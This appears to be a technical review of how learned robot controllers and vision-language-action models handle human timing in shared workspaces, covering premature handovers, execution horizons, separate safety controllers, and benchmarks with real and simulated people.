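A factory safety system has to meet a much stricter target than 95%. Collaborative robot applications commonly need fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) tried to show that a camera system with a learned predictor could meet that target.

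Their software tracks 13 of a person's joints and uses two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds. It uses conformal prediction to size a sphere around each predicted joint position, intended to contain the joint 99.99% of the time. Before each small movement, a separate program checks that the arm can make it and then stop completely without entering the space the person might occupy. If the check fails, the arm follows the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop.

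Another program monitors the input for images and movements unlike those in the training data. When it detects any, the system temporarily reuses an earlier prediction instead of stopping at once. This reduced interruptions by 24%, though the 99.99% figure does not strictly apply to a reused prediction.

The median predicted region was 7.6 times smaller than one based on ISO's 2.0 m/s, so the arm could keep working with a person much closer. But more joint positions fell outside their spheres, about 1.6 in 10,000 compared with 0.05 in 10,000 for the fixed speed. The rate may have exceeded the target of one in 10,000 because the calibration and test data came from different people.

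A miss is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person. Thumm and colleagues therefore calculate

dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(contact, if the prediction fails)

A safety check every 4 ms amounts to 900,000 checks an hour. From the test recordings, the researchers estimated that at least one joint would leave its sphere in no more than 1.3% of predictions. To estimate the last term, they used the failed predictions and placed the person at random positions around a simulated arm 265 billion times. In four of these trials, the arm touched the person after the safety check had passed.

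Four events are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers used a cautious upper limit of about 8 in 100 billion. Multiplying the three numbers gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 120 years of continuous operation. They report 99.999% confidence in this limit under the test conditions.

Calibration accounted for most of the reduction in the limit. Without it, when the system relied on the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty, the limit rose to 0.016 dangerous failures per hour, or one every 62 hours. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs had almost no effect, because it removed only two of 436 failed predictions.

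### Which people the bound covers

The confidence figure covers chance variation in the test data, but not the possibility that future workers will behave differently from the people in the recordings. Seven people were recorded, five for training, one for calibration and one for the test.

| Condition behind the bound | Someone it leaves out |
|---|---|
| One person is in view throughout | A worker who steps out and comes back for a spanner |
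| No part of the body moves faster than 2.0 m/s | A young worker who reaches quickly from shoulder height |
| The person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour | A packer who works beside the arm all shift |
| A failed prediction is equally likely anywhere in the area | Someone who lunges when a part slips from the gripper |

The researchers removed faster movements from the test data because ISO's standard also assumes that none occur, but the press experiments described earlier recorded many. The limit also depends on how long the person spends in the arm's path. If that were 23 minutes an hour instead of 2.3, the limit would rise roughly tenfold, well above the target.

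The last condition is probably the hardest to justify. Random placement means that prediction errors are unrelated to the person's position, but people have reasons to move suddenly near a robot, for example to catch a falling part or pull back from a moving gripper. If predictions fail more often there, the true rate of dangerous failures could be much higher than the calculated rate. Checking this would require recordings of people working beside the actual robot, including some who are hurried or new to it.

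Thumm and colleagues describe their result as "necessary but not sufficient" for certification. The relevant standard also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and their system has no backup if its only processing channel fails. In their tests with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of tests.

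## A learned robot assistant that handed over tools too early

A vision-language-action model usually has no separate prediction of the person's behaviour that software could correct. Its timing assumptions come from its training recordings and from how the robot carries out the model's output.

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that passed tools and parts to a person at a table. The arm should have held each tool until the person put out a hand, but it sometimes handed it over before the person was ready. The early handovers came from a standard way of training and running such robots, not from a breakdown or anything unusual the person did.

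### How the robot learned its job

In each recorded demonstration, one person sat at the table and did the human part of the job while another steered the arm with a hand controller. The longest job, assembling a radio, took about five and a half minutes and included ten handovers. The robot received no spoken requests during the work, so it had to judge from its two cameras when the person wanted something.

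The researchers further trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained to handle many kinds of objects, on 100 demonstrations. In a separate test with fewer demonstrations, 20 were enough for the robot to handle the radio parts without errors, but it needed up to 60 to learn the handovers reliably. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included no work with people.

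The model uses one set of camera images and position readings to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In this case a chunk had 16 movements. The training data contained ten movements per second, so each chunk covered 1.6 seconds of a demonstration.

The robot can carry out part of the chunk and then switch to a new prediction. The execution horizon is the number of movements it carries out before switching. With a horizon of 4, it makes the first four movements and discards the other twelve.

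Predicting movements in chunks makes them smoother. It also fixes a problem with robots that predicted only their next movement, which could freeze during a pause because the images hardly changed and the model kept predicting that the arm should stay still. A model that predicts chunks can learn to stay still for a certain number of steps and then move. That works well when the robot is alone, but when a person decides how long the pause lasts, the learned number of steps may be wrong.

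### How a recording of waiting teaches the robot to move

In a typical demonstration, the operator keeps the robot's arm still until the person puts out a hand, then moves the arm forward. Software turns the recording into training examples, each pairing the images from one moment with the chunk of 16 movements that followed. An example that starts a second before the handover therefore pairs images of someone still working with a chunk that begins with waiting and ends in a handover.

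Xu and colleagues call this "action leakage". The chunk covers two of the person's intentions, first to keep working and then to take the tool, but the images show only the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that the person works for ten seconds and then puts out a hand, and the operator starts to move the arm 0.3 seconds later. The recording yields 100 training examples from before the hand appeared.

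| Part of the chunk | Examples, out of 100, in which it includes some of the handover |
|---|---|
| All 16 movements | 12 |
| First 12 movements | 8 |
| First 4 movements | 0 |

A robot with a horizon of 4 would never reach the leaked movement in this example, because the operator's reaction time delays that movement past the first few steps. Real recordings are less tidy, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

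Images from the last second of a wait look much like images from any other second. The model cannot distinguish them, so it usually predicts that the arm should stay still but occasionally predicts the start of a handover. One such chunk may move the arm only slightly, but the next images then show the arm in a position it rarely or never occupied during the recorded waits, where the model's predictions are less reliable. The arm can then drift further until it completes a handover that nobody asked for.

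More recordings of waiting make this less likely but do not prevent it. If the person in the example worked for 30 seconds instead of 10, the share of examples with leaked movement in the first 12 steps would fall from 8% to under 3%, but the same eight would remain.

### Five minutes beside an idle person

To measure the fault, Xu and colleagues had the robot hold an object at a point just before a handover while a person sat still for five minutes. Every handover in that time was premature.

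In the radio task with a horizon of 12, the robot made an average of seven premature handovers in five minutes. With a correction called steering, it made none. The researchers ran each version only twice, and the count without steering varied widely, with a standard deviation of four.

A larger test, with eight trials for each setting, gave much lower numbers:

| Execution horizon | Premature handovers per trial, no steering | Premature handovers per trial, with steering |
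|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

An average of 0.1 means one premature handover in eight trials, so the differences between horizons of 4, 8 and 12 could easily be due to chance. Only the increase at 16 is clear. At a horizon of 12, the two tests differ by a factor of about 35, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the particular handover, or that two runs were too few to estimate it. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often such robots act too early in general.

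People at a real workbench are also rarely idle, and the researchers noticed more false starts when the person moved, so false starts could be more common there. But most real waits are much shorter than five minutes. The researchers recorded one false start in 20 runs in which the robot, with a horizon of 8 and no steering, helped a person build a small chair.

### Steering towards waiting positions

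Steering makes the robot more likely to keep waiting, without retraining the model. The software first searches the demonstrations for places where the arm tended to wait. When the arm is near one of these waiting positions, the model generates 16 candidate chunks instead of one. Each candidate gets a reward, r, between 0 and 1, which is high if the chunk ends close to the waiting position and low if it moves away. The software then adjusts the probability of each chunk:

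P(chunk, steered) ∝ P(chunk) × e^(2r)

A chunk with a reward of 1 becomes about seven times as likely as before, relative to one with a reward of 0. The software makes this adjustment in stages while the model generates the candidates, copying those with high rewards and dropping those with low ones. The robot then carries out the finished candidate with the highest reward.

A second mechanism pulls the arm's target positions back towards the waiting position, so that the arm doesn't drift away in small steps. Both mechanisms were needed to eliminate premature handovers. With a horizon of 16, the average number of premature handovers was 1.5 with the pull alone, 0.4 with the choice among candidates alone, and zero with both.

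The robot can still leave its waiting position because the images change when the person puts out a hand. Ideally, all 16 candidates would then move the robot toward the hand, so every reward would be close to zero and steering would have no effect. But if even one candidate would keep it waiting, the robot chooses that one. If 1% of the chunks the model generates after the hand appears are waiting chunks, the chance that at least one of the 16 is a waiting chunk is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

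This preference for waiting probably explains most of the robot's slower reactions with steering. Over 50 handovers with a horizon of 12, its mean reaction time, from the person's signal to its first response, was 403 milliseconds (ms) with steering and 285 ms without. Generating 16 candidates took 89 ms instead of 67 ms, which accounts for only about a fifth of the difference.

Steering also depends on the waiting positions in the demonstrations. If the arm drifts too far from all of them, it behaves like an unsteered robot. If steering pulls the arm too strongly toward a waiting position, the robot may never leave it to hand over the tool.

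### What 16 people experienced

Xu and colleagues compared two ways to prevent premature handovers, a short horizon and steering, in a study with 16 people aged 19 to 55, most of whom knew little about robots. Each person assembled the radio twice, once with a horizon of 4 and no steering, and once with a horizon of 12 and steering. Half of them probably found the second session easier because they had practised, but the researchers balanced the order to cancel this out.

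| Measure | Horizon of 4 | Horizon of 12 with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | Longer | Shorter |
| Failures that required someone to reset the robot | More | Fewer |
| Mistakes the robot recovered from, such as a missed grasp | Fewer | More |
| Premature handovers | None | None |
| Collisions with the person's hand | 0.06 per person | 0.5 per person |
| People who preferred it | 5 | 11 |

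The differences in time, failures, mistakes and collisions were statistically significant. People who preferred the longer horizon found the robot smoother and faster, and the other five thought the shorter one was more accurate. The questionnaires on workload, usability and teamwork showed no significant difference. Both versions scored below average for usability, perhaps because the robot failed about once per session.

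The robot touched an outstretched hand eight times with the longer horizon and once with the shorter one. Most of these touches were light, nobody was hurt, and nobody mentioned them as a source of discomfort. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so the real difference could be smaller.

Steering was probably not the main cause, since it has an effect only at the waiting positions and seven of the eight collisions happened elsewhere. Xu and colleagues blame the longer horizon, which kept the robot following an old prediction while the hand moved. Most of the people the robot touched had also held out a hand higher than the people in the demonstrations, or near the edge of the camera's view. The robot therefore depended on where people put their hands as well as when.

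The two versions differed in both horizon and steering, so the study does not show the effect of steering alone. It shows that people may prefer a robot that touches them more often. A company that chose the settings by speed and customer preference would have chosen the version with eight times as many collisions.

### How late a response can be

The execution horizon limits how soon the robot can respond to a moving hand, and Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits in *FASTER*. The robot responds only after the model has received an image of the hand and generated a new chunk from it. If the hand moves just before the model takes its next image, the reaction time is only the time the model takes to generate a chunk, called the inference time. If the hand moves just after the model takes an image, the chunk generated from that image doesn't account for the movement, and the response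 has to wait for the next chunk.

Many robots use overlapping inference, which means that the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. In that case,

longest reaction time = inference time + execution time

Execution time is the horizon divided by the number of movements per second. If the hand is equally likely to move at any moment, the mean reaction time is the inference time plus half the execution time.

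Xu and colleagues ran their robot 1.5 times faster than the demonstrations, at 15 movements per second. The table shows the formula's results for the two versions from their study, with a person's speed set at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption among safety engineers.

| | Horizon of 4 | Horizon of 12 with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Inference time | 0.067 s | 0.089 s |
| Execution time | 0.27 s | 0.80 s |
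| Longest reaction time | 0.33 s | 0.89 s |
| Distance a hand travels in that time | 0.53 m | 1.42 m |
| Mean reaction time from the formula | 0.20 s | 0.49 s |

A person's arm is shorter than 1.42 metres, so someone could complete a reach before the robot began to respond. Camera and motor delays can add to the reaction times. If the robot stops moving while the model computes, the longest reaction times rise to 0.40 and 0.98 seconds.

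With steering, the measured mean of 0.403 seconds is shorter than the formula's 0.49 seconds. One likely reason is that the software skips the first movement or two of a new chunk when this makes a smoother join, which shortens the execution time. Without steering, the measured mean of 0.285 seconds is well below the formula's 0.47 seconds. Some of those handovers may have looked quick because the arm had started to move too early.

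Inference time depends on the computer. Lu and colleagues ran π0.5 at 30 movements per second on two graphics cards, using the shortest horizon each card could sustain. With overlapping inference, the mean reaction time was 130 ms on a fast card and 470 ms on a cheaper one. Their method, which produces the first movement of a chunk before the rest is finished, cut these times to 112 and 372 ms. A robot can therefore respond much more slowly than it did in testing if a company replaces its computer with a cheaper one, even with the same trained model.

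### Do shorter horizons always help?

The formula suggests that the horizon should be as short as possible. Two studies from November 2026 tested this with moving objects, and both found that the best horizon depended on the rest of the system.

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 again controlled a robot arm, which had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. After 1,000 steps of training on the task, the model did best with a horizon of 5, succeeding in 71% of trials. After 5,000 steps, it did best with a horizon of 15, at 67%. The more heavily trained model had learned to begin each chunk with almost no movement. With a short horizon, the robot barely moved before it took a new image, and the new image looked so similar to the last that the model predicted the same slow start.

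Even the successful attempts were slower with the shorter horizon. With the 5,000-step model, they averaged 15.1 seconds with a horizon of 5 and 8.6 seconds with a horizon of 15. Something similar may have happened in the radio study, where the robot with the shorter horizon took longer to commit to a handover. A person at a workbench can mistake such hesitation for a stop, and people have reached towards paused robots before.

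Wen and colleagues, whose simulated arm set a bowl on a moving plate, calculated how old the image behind each movement was on average:

average age = inference time + (horizon − 1) / 2

The horizon and inference time are given here in steps of 50 ms. With overlapping inference, the horizon must be at least as long as the inference time, or the next chunk will not be ready. If inference takes one step, cutting the horizon from 5 to 1 reduces the average age from 150 to 50 ms. If inference takes four steps, the horizon can fall only to 4, which reduces the average age from 300 to 275 ms. The results followed this pattern. With one step of inference, the shortest horizon raised the success rate on a fairly fast plate from 51.5% to 70.0%, but with four steps it brought no consistent benefit.

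The best horizon for the same model and task also depended on which computer ran the model. It was 2 for the robot's onboard computer, 1 for a fast nearby server, 4 for a shared server that limited each robot to five requests a second, and 5 for a distant cloud server.

Frequent new predictions cause another difficulty, because the arm jerks if a new chunk starts far from where the arm is. Li and colleagues found that methods for joining chunks smoothly did better than methods that only produced them faster. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated games such as throwing and catching, the success rate of plain overlapping inference fell from 91.5% to 49.0% as the delay grew from zero to four steps. With the paper's method for aligning successive chunks, the success rate was 68.3% with a four-step delay.

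As a compromise, the horizon could stay short while the robot waits and lengthen once it moves. Li and colleagues tried a method that shortens the horizon when the model's candidate chunks disagree, but it never beat the best fixed horizon, partly because generating the extra candidates took time. Disagreement was also a poor guide to when a new image would help, since the candidates can agree even when an object is about to move. This would matter during a handover, because if the candidates agreed on starting too early, the method would not shorten the horizon.

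These studies measured how well a robot follows an object, such as a cube on a belt, and the task never required it to wait for a signal. They therefore provide little evidence about premature action, which a shorter horizon still helps prevent by discarding the later part of each chunk. They do show that a horizon that works well on one robot may make another hesitate, so engineers need to retest it whenever they retrain the model or change the computer.

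### A separate safety controller

Engineers could accept the model's imperfect timing and put a separate safety controller between the model and the motors. The controller checks each movement shortly before the arm makes it and can slow, stop or change it. The controller does not have to wait for a new chunk, so the horizon no longer determines how soon the robot can stop.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested such a controller on a real arm in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. The software turns each chunk into a smooth planned path. The arm keeps moving only while it can still stop safely, as in the camera system described earlier. But this controller allows for everywhere the person could reach, instead of relying on a learned prediction, and it repeats the check up to 1,000 times a second.

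The researchers ran 30 trials of each combination of task and model, with and without the controller.

| Task | Share of time in an unsafe state without the controller | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a moving hand | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with a vision-language-action model | 41% | 77% | 80% |
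| Putting a fork into a mouth | 85% | 63% | 63% |

Every trial without the controller included some time in an unsafe state, and no trial with it did. A state counted as unsafe if a person could have run into the arm while it was moving with more energy than the task allowed, even if the arm hit no one. The feeding trials in the table used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, although the researchers also demonstrated the task with a real person.

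The controller had little effect on success because it brakes the arm along its planned path, which keeps the arm in positions covered by the demonstrations. A common alternative pushes the arm aside to keep it away from the person. In the sorting task, that method succeeded in only 43% of trials, because it often pushed the arm into positions missing from the demonstrations, and the model could not recover. Römer and colleagues also withheld the arm's speed from the model, so that braking would not produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

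In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reported better results for a controller that steers the arm around obstacles. In simulation, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23% of trials without the controller and 91% with it, and its overall success rate rose from 49% to 55.5%. But in one of the four groups of tasks, success fell from 49.5% to 39%. The model repeatedly attempted to pick up objects that the controller prevented it from touching.

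Much of the benefit came from protecting the object in the gripper as well as the arm. Without that protection, the rate of avoided collisions was 77%. Protecting the object matters for a robot that carries screwdrivers, because the tip may reach a person before the gripper does.

Wilkinson and colleagues' controller adjusted a real arm's movement 150 times a second, using a map of obstacles that it updated 40 times a second. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 cm between map updates, compared with up to 1.42 metres before the steered robot in the radio study responds. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm avoided both and completed its task twice. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't handle obstacles above a certain speed, because the map lags behind a fast object and the arm may be unable to move away quickly enough.

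A separate controller still relies on timing assumptions, but engineers can find and check them. The safety guarantee for the controller built by Römer and colleagues holds only if people stay below a set speed and acceleration, and sensors measure their position within a known error. It no longer applies if someone lunges faster than the limit or the robot's arm hides their hand from the camera. A controller also needs enough computing power to run on schedule, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) points out that, unlike a typical factory safety system, it may have to share a computer with the model.

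Handovers are harder to make safe than side-by-side work because the robot has to come within the person's reach. A robot keeping the usual separation distance would stop before it got there. Wilkinson and colleagues let their robot arm touch its target by removing the target from the obstacle map, but in a handover the target is in or next to the person's hand, the part that most needs protection.

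Römer and colleagues instead limited the energy of a possible impact to 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away and 0.014 joules for one that the gripper might clamp. If we assume that the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. Most of the light touches in the radio study might have been within such limits, so this kind of controller would not necessarily have prevented them.

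The controller would not prevent a premature handover either. The arm would slow down as it approached, but it could still hold out a screwdriver in front of someone who was using both hands to fit a part. The controller checks whether a movement could hurt the person, but the model's error was in predicting whether the person wanted the movement. To block it, engineers would have to add a rule about when a person is ready, for example that an open hand must first cross a certain line. That is the kind of hand-written timing assumption that learning from demonstrations was meant to replace.

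## Training and testing learned robots with people in the workspace

Most recordings used to train robots show a robot working alone, so they don't show a person reaching across the arm's path or the arm waiting for someone to finish. Engineers can include people in the recordings to give the robot examples of waiting and giving way, instead of writing rules about when a person is ready.

### Robots that start without being asked

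Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested what robots do when the signal to begin is missing. They gave six trained models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen and ran each model from 200 starting positions. Every model moved the arm every time. Five of the six completed an unrequested task in 31% to 94% of runs. The highest rate was for π0.5, the model that Xu and colleagues used in their tool-passing robot.

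The researchers trace this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot finishes the job, and some developers also delete the moments when the arm is still. The model therefore never gets an example in which the right response is to do nothing.

Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models from moving. It was more effective to compare the model's first action chunk with the one it produced for an empty instruction, and to hold the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five models, but with π0.5 it also blocked 22% of genuine instructions.

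Jang and colleagues also retrained a model with examples of holding still. It then completed no tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. When the instruction named an object that was not there, it still started every time. It had apparently learned to recognise inputs that don't look like instructions, but not to check whether it could carry out an instruction. These tests used written instructions and no people, but a robot that waits for a gesture can fail in the same way.

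### Recording people on purpose

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded 10,563 demonstrations of 60 tasks (164 hours in total), all with a person present. One operator steered two robot arms with hand controllers while another person worked at the same table. In a third of the tasks, the person and robot did a job together. For example, the person lifted objects off a shelf so the robot could dust it. In another third, they did separate jobs in the same space, such as sorting different kinds of waste. In the rest, the person directed the robot, for instance by pointing at a container.

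The researchers set rules for the recordings to prevent particular timing errors.

| Rule | Error it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Both operators act only on what they see the other do, with no signals outside the cameras' view | Moving on a cue that the robot cannot detect |
| The robot's operator pulls the arms back when a collision is about to happen | Carrying on, or stopping in the person's way |
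| The person works at different speeds in different episodes | Keeping to one fixed pace |
| The person waits a random time before pointing | Starting as soon as the instruction arrives |

The first rule is needed because the operators know the sequence of steps. If an operator starts the arm from memory, just before the other person points, the robot in that example moves for no visible reason. A model trained on many such examples learns to start early.

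If the person always points as soon as the instruction is given, the model can learn to respond to either the instruction or the gesture. Random waits before the gesture separate the two. In the recordings of a robot putting bread into a container, the episodes were split equally among no wait and waits of 1–5, 5–10, 10–20 and 20–30 seconds. With these waits, the pointing hand still predicted when the arm would move, but the instruction no longer did.

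This makes recording slower. The bread episodes lasted about 32 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for the same task without a person.

### Two failures during development

Song and colleagues settled on some of these rules after earlier versions failed. When they first recorded waste sorting, the robot's operators stopped the arm in place whenever the person came close, and the robot trained on these recordings often hit the person. After the operators began pulling the arm back instead, the robot learned to move out of the way.

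The paper does not explain why pausing failed. One possible reason is that a paused arm looks much like a moving one in a single camera image, so the model has trouble distinguishing when to stop from when to continue. Retreating is a distinct movement, and it also takes the arm out of the person's path. Stopping is still a sensible response for a separate safety system that triggers at a fixed distance, but a learned policy only imitates stopping and may do so late or not at all.

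In the other early failure, the person in the training data pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot began to act before the gesture. When the training data included random waits, the robot waited without moving for up to four minutes until the person pointed, eight times the longest recorded wait.

Going from a ten-second wait to a four-minute one is a smaller change for the model than it seems, because the model receives camera images and arm positions but no clock, and someone sitting still looks much the same after either. The researchers do not report how many long waits they tested. A single four-minute wait without a false start would rule out, with 95% confidence, only false-start rates above about one every 80 seconds. Even that result would be a clear improvement on the seven premature handovers in five minutes that Xu and colleagues recorded in one test.

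The random waits may explain only part of the improvement. In the main tests, the robot carried out only the first four movements of each chunk, which also helps to prevent premature action. The paper gives no failure rates for the early versions, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

### What changed with people in the data

Song and colleagues trained two models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on six of the tasks, using about 200 demonstrations of each. For the four tasks that didn't require a partner, they also trained comparison versions on about 200 demonstrations without a person. They then tested each version in 20 trials per task with a person present.

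Both models improved most when the person and robot did separate jobs in the same space. π0.5 improved little at fetching a donut the person pointed to, because the written instruction already gave the donut's position in the row.

The researchers also watched the videos and counted conflicts, moments when the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting.

| Task | π0.5 retreated | GR00T N1.6 retreated |
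|---|---|---|
| Sorting waste | 43 of 43 conflicts | 89% of 47 conflicts |
| Packing boxes | 49 of 49 conflicts | 95% of 63 conflicts |

Retreating in all 92 conflicts is a strong result, but still consistent with a collision in up to about 4% of conflicts. Box packing involved about three conflicts per trial, so at that rate one trial in nine would include a collision. The count also leaves out everything after the first failure in a trial, so it does not show whether a robot that had just dropped a can would still move out of the way.

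The comparison with robots trained alone probably exaggerates how much the models learned about giving way. Those robots had never had a person in their camera images, and an unfamiliar sight can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to timing. The researchers credit the recording rules as a whole, and note that having a person present was not enough in the early versions.

Even the better model, π0.5, took an average of 7.1 seconds to reach the donut after the person began to point, with a standard deviation of 4.7 seconds. This includes the arm's travel, so the robot's first response came sooner. But a customer who sees little happen for several seconds may reach for the donut just as the arm arrives.

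Training with people also introduced an assumption about timing. A robot trained only on recordings of bread storage with a person present waited for the person's gesture even when nobody was there. Training on recordings both with and without a person solved this. In tests on waste sorting and bread storage, robots trained on both kinds of recording did best whether or not a person was present.

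Engineers may not need hundreds of new demonstrations for every job. Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on 41 other tasks with people. After training on only 50 demonstrations of waste sorting, it matched a version trained directly on 200.

### When the person interferes

The people in these recordings mostly cooperated. In *HRIBench* (unrelated to a 2025 benchmark of the same name), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested robots with simulated people who got in the way. They trained three models on 13 tasks, with 50 examples per task, and kept ten other runs of each task for testing.

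| What the simulated person does | Best success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs the robot by gesture or demonstration | 0.53 | 0.36–0.70 |
| Works together with the robot | 0.50 | 0.39–0.61 |
| Interferes with the robot's work | 0.10 | 0.03–0.26 |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated here from the number of runs implied by the published rates. The first two rows overlap so much that instructing may be no easier for robots than working together. The drop when people interfered is too large to be chance, and all three models scored 0.10.

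When people gave instructions, the robots often misread the gesture or started before it was complete. In joint work, they moved too early or too late. When someone interfered, they frequently continued with the original plan. They got perfect scores for step order, although that order no longer suited the situation. The chess robot in Moscow seems to have done something similar when it continued its capture after the boy had moved.

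*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tasks are possible at all, using a conventional program that is given the exact positions of the objects in 37 simulated tasks. When the program also received the person's position and actions, it succeeded in 99% of runs. Without that information it succeeded in 48%, and in almost none of the runs in which the person picked up an object the robot was about to use. The robot could physically do these tasks, so most of the difference came from knowing what the person was doing.

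The best learned policy was π0, an earlier version of π0.5, which succeeded in 19% of runs. It succeeded in 31% of runs when the person worked nearby on something unrelated and in 9% when the person interrupted. Timing explains only some of the failures. Across the learned policies, 60% to 66% of failures were in handling objects or recovering after the person had changed something, and 22% to 27% were collisions.

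Task success was also a poor predictor of safety. π0 touched the simulated person in 21% of runs. ACT, an older imitation-learning method, did so in 10% but completed only about half as many tasks. A robot that gets less done may have fewer chances to hit someone.

Robots can score much higher when people are easier to work with. In *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model π0.5 succeeded in 83% to 89% of tasks that involved interacting with a simulated person. The harder versions of these tasks changed the person's position or the wording of the instruction, and did not focus on when the person acted. A company that reports a success rate "with people present" should therefore say what the people did.

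### From simulated people to a real arm

Simulation would be especially valuable for training if it taught robots to cope with real people, because a simulated collision hurts nobody. Liu and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using a small robot arm and the GR00T N1.5 model. They trained one version of the model on 20 real demonstrations per task, and another on simulated examples of the same tasks followed by the same real demonstrations.

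The simulated examples raised the total from 3 successes in 30 trials to 13 in 30. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In the task with an interfering person, the robot went from no successes in ten trials to four in ten, but that is too few trials to be sure of an improvement.

It is unclear whether the simulated people caused the gain, because the better version also had more practice at the tasks. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with the same amount of simulated practice but no person.

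Zhou and colleagues compared simulated training with and without a person, using a real arm that put objects into a bin. Both versions had the same amount of simulated training and no real demonstrations. When the person helped by putting in one of the objects, the version trained with a person succeeded in 10 of 30 trials, compared with 4 of 30 for the other. When the person picked up or held an object the robot needed, both versions failed every time. The first difference could be chance, and the second result suggests that a simulated interruption is a poor substitute for a real one. Liu and colleagues' robot sometimes coped, which may be because of its 20 real demonstrations, though the robots and tasks also differed.

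### Whose timing these tests contain

Simulated people do only what their designers allow. In HRIBench, a program generated 2,000 examples of people and robots moving together, and only 786 passed the checks. The checks removed physically impossible scenes and also those in which the person's joints missed their target areas. Real people sometimes point vaguely or stop a hand short of the robot, and an example showing either can fail such a check. Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation".

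Simulated people are also less responsive than real ones. HRIBench fixes the timing of each interference in advance, whatever the robot does. HARP-Bench can trigger an interruption when the gripper comes close to an object, but the person then follows a stored movement. Neither benchmark simulates a person becoming impatient when the arm is slow or flinching when it moves fast.

The tests by Song and colleagues used real people, but under favourable conditions. For each task, one person who appeared in the policy's training data carried out all the main trials, wearing the clothing colour most common in that data. In the waste-sorting and packing tests, this person picked up objects in a predetermined order. The published protocol does not specify how fast to move. Controlling the person, clothing and order makes a test easier to repeat, but it removes much of the variation that causes timing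 failures.

About ten trained employees appeared in the recordings. They had safety briefings on keeping their distance, wore no loose accessories and rested for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of work. These are good precautions, but as a result the robot's examples of human behaviour include few tired people, and everyone in them had been warned about the arms.

The researchers did test some unfamiliar conditions. With two testers who were not in the training data, average success fell from 76% to 64%. Most of the extra failures were in handling objects, but the robots also misunderstood more pointing gestures. Success fell similarly, to 65%, when people wore new clothing colours. Blurring faces in the training data made almost no difference, which suggests that the robots rely on posture and arm movements. If so, they would get little information from signs such as someone looking away.

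Tests with two people showed a clearer gap in the robot's training. The people stood side by side and took turns sorting waste, and π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time. Every training recording had shown only one person, so the robot had no example of retreating from one hand while another came from the side.

The number of trials limits the precision of all these results. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, calculates that with ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 83% as the lower limit on the success rate of a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one would take about 356 trials of each robot. Song and colleagues ran 20 trials per task and reported no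 margins of error for their success rates, so the large differences they found are more reliable than the small ones.

### What a test with untrained people would need

Test participants should be people who have never worked with the robot, and the instructions should tell them what to achieve but not in what order or how fast. A customer in a shop would not know that the robot needs a pause before a gesture. People adjust to a robot within a few attempts, so researchers should report each person's first attempts separately. An average over 20 attempts would hide most early mistakes.

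People behaving normally may depart from the robot's timing assumptions too rarely to test it well, so the test should create situations in which they are likely to do so.

| Departure | How to make it likely | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Let people take a tool without telling them when the robot will release it | The arm's position and speed when they reach |
| Too late | Ring a phone just before the handover | False starts per minute of waiting |
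| Out of order | Let people choose which part to fit first | Whether the robot continues its old plan |
| At an unusual speed | Pay for each finished box, and include people who move slowly | The closest distance between hand and arm |
| Back in the space after leaving | Leave a part they will need near the robot | Whether the arm restarts before they are clear |

These measures count errors per opportunity, whereas an overall success rate can hide rare collisions by counting them together with more frequent failures, such as dropped objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures do not directly show whether a robot waits appropriately.

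To show with 95% confidence that a robot touches people in fewer than 1% of conflicts, researchers would need about 300 independent conflicts without a single contact. Repeated trials with the same person are not independent, because a cautious person is cautious every time. A standard correction is

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

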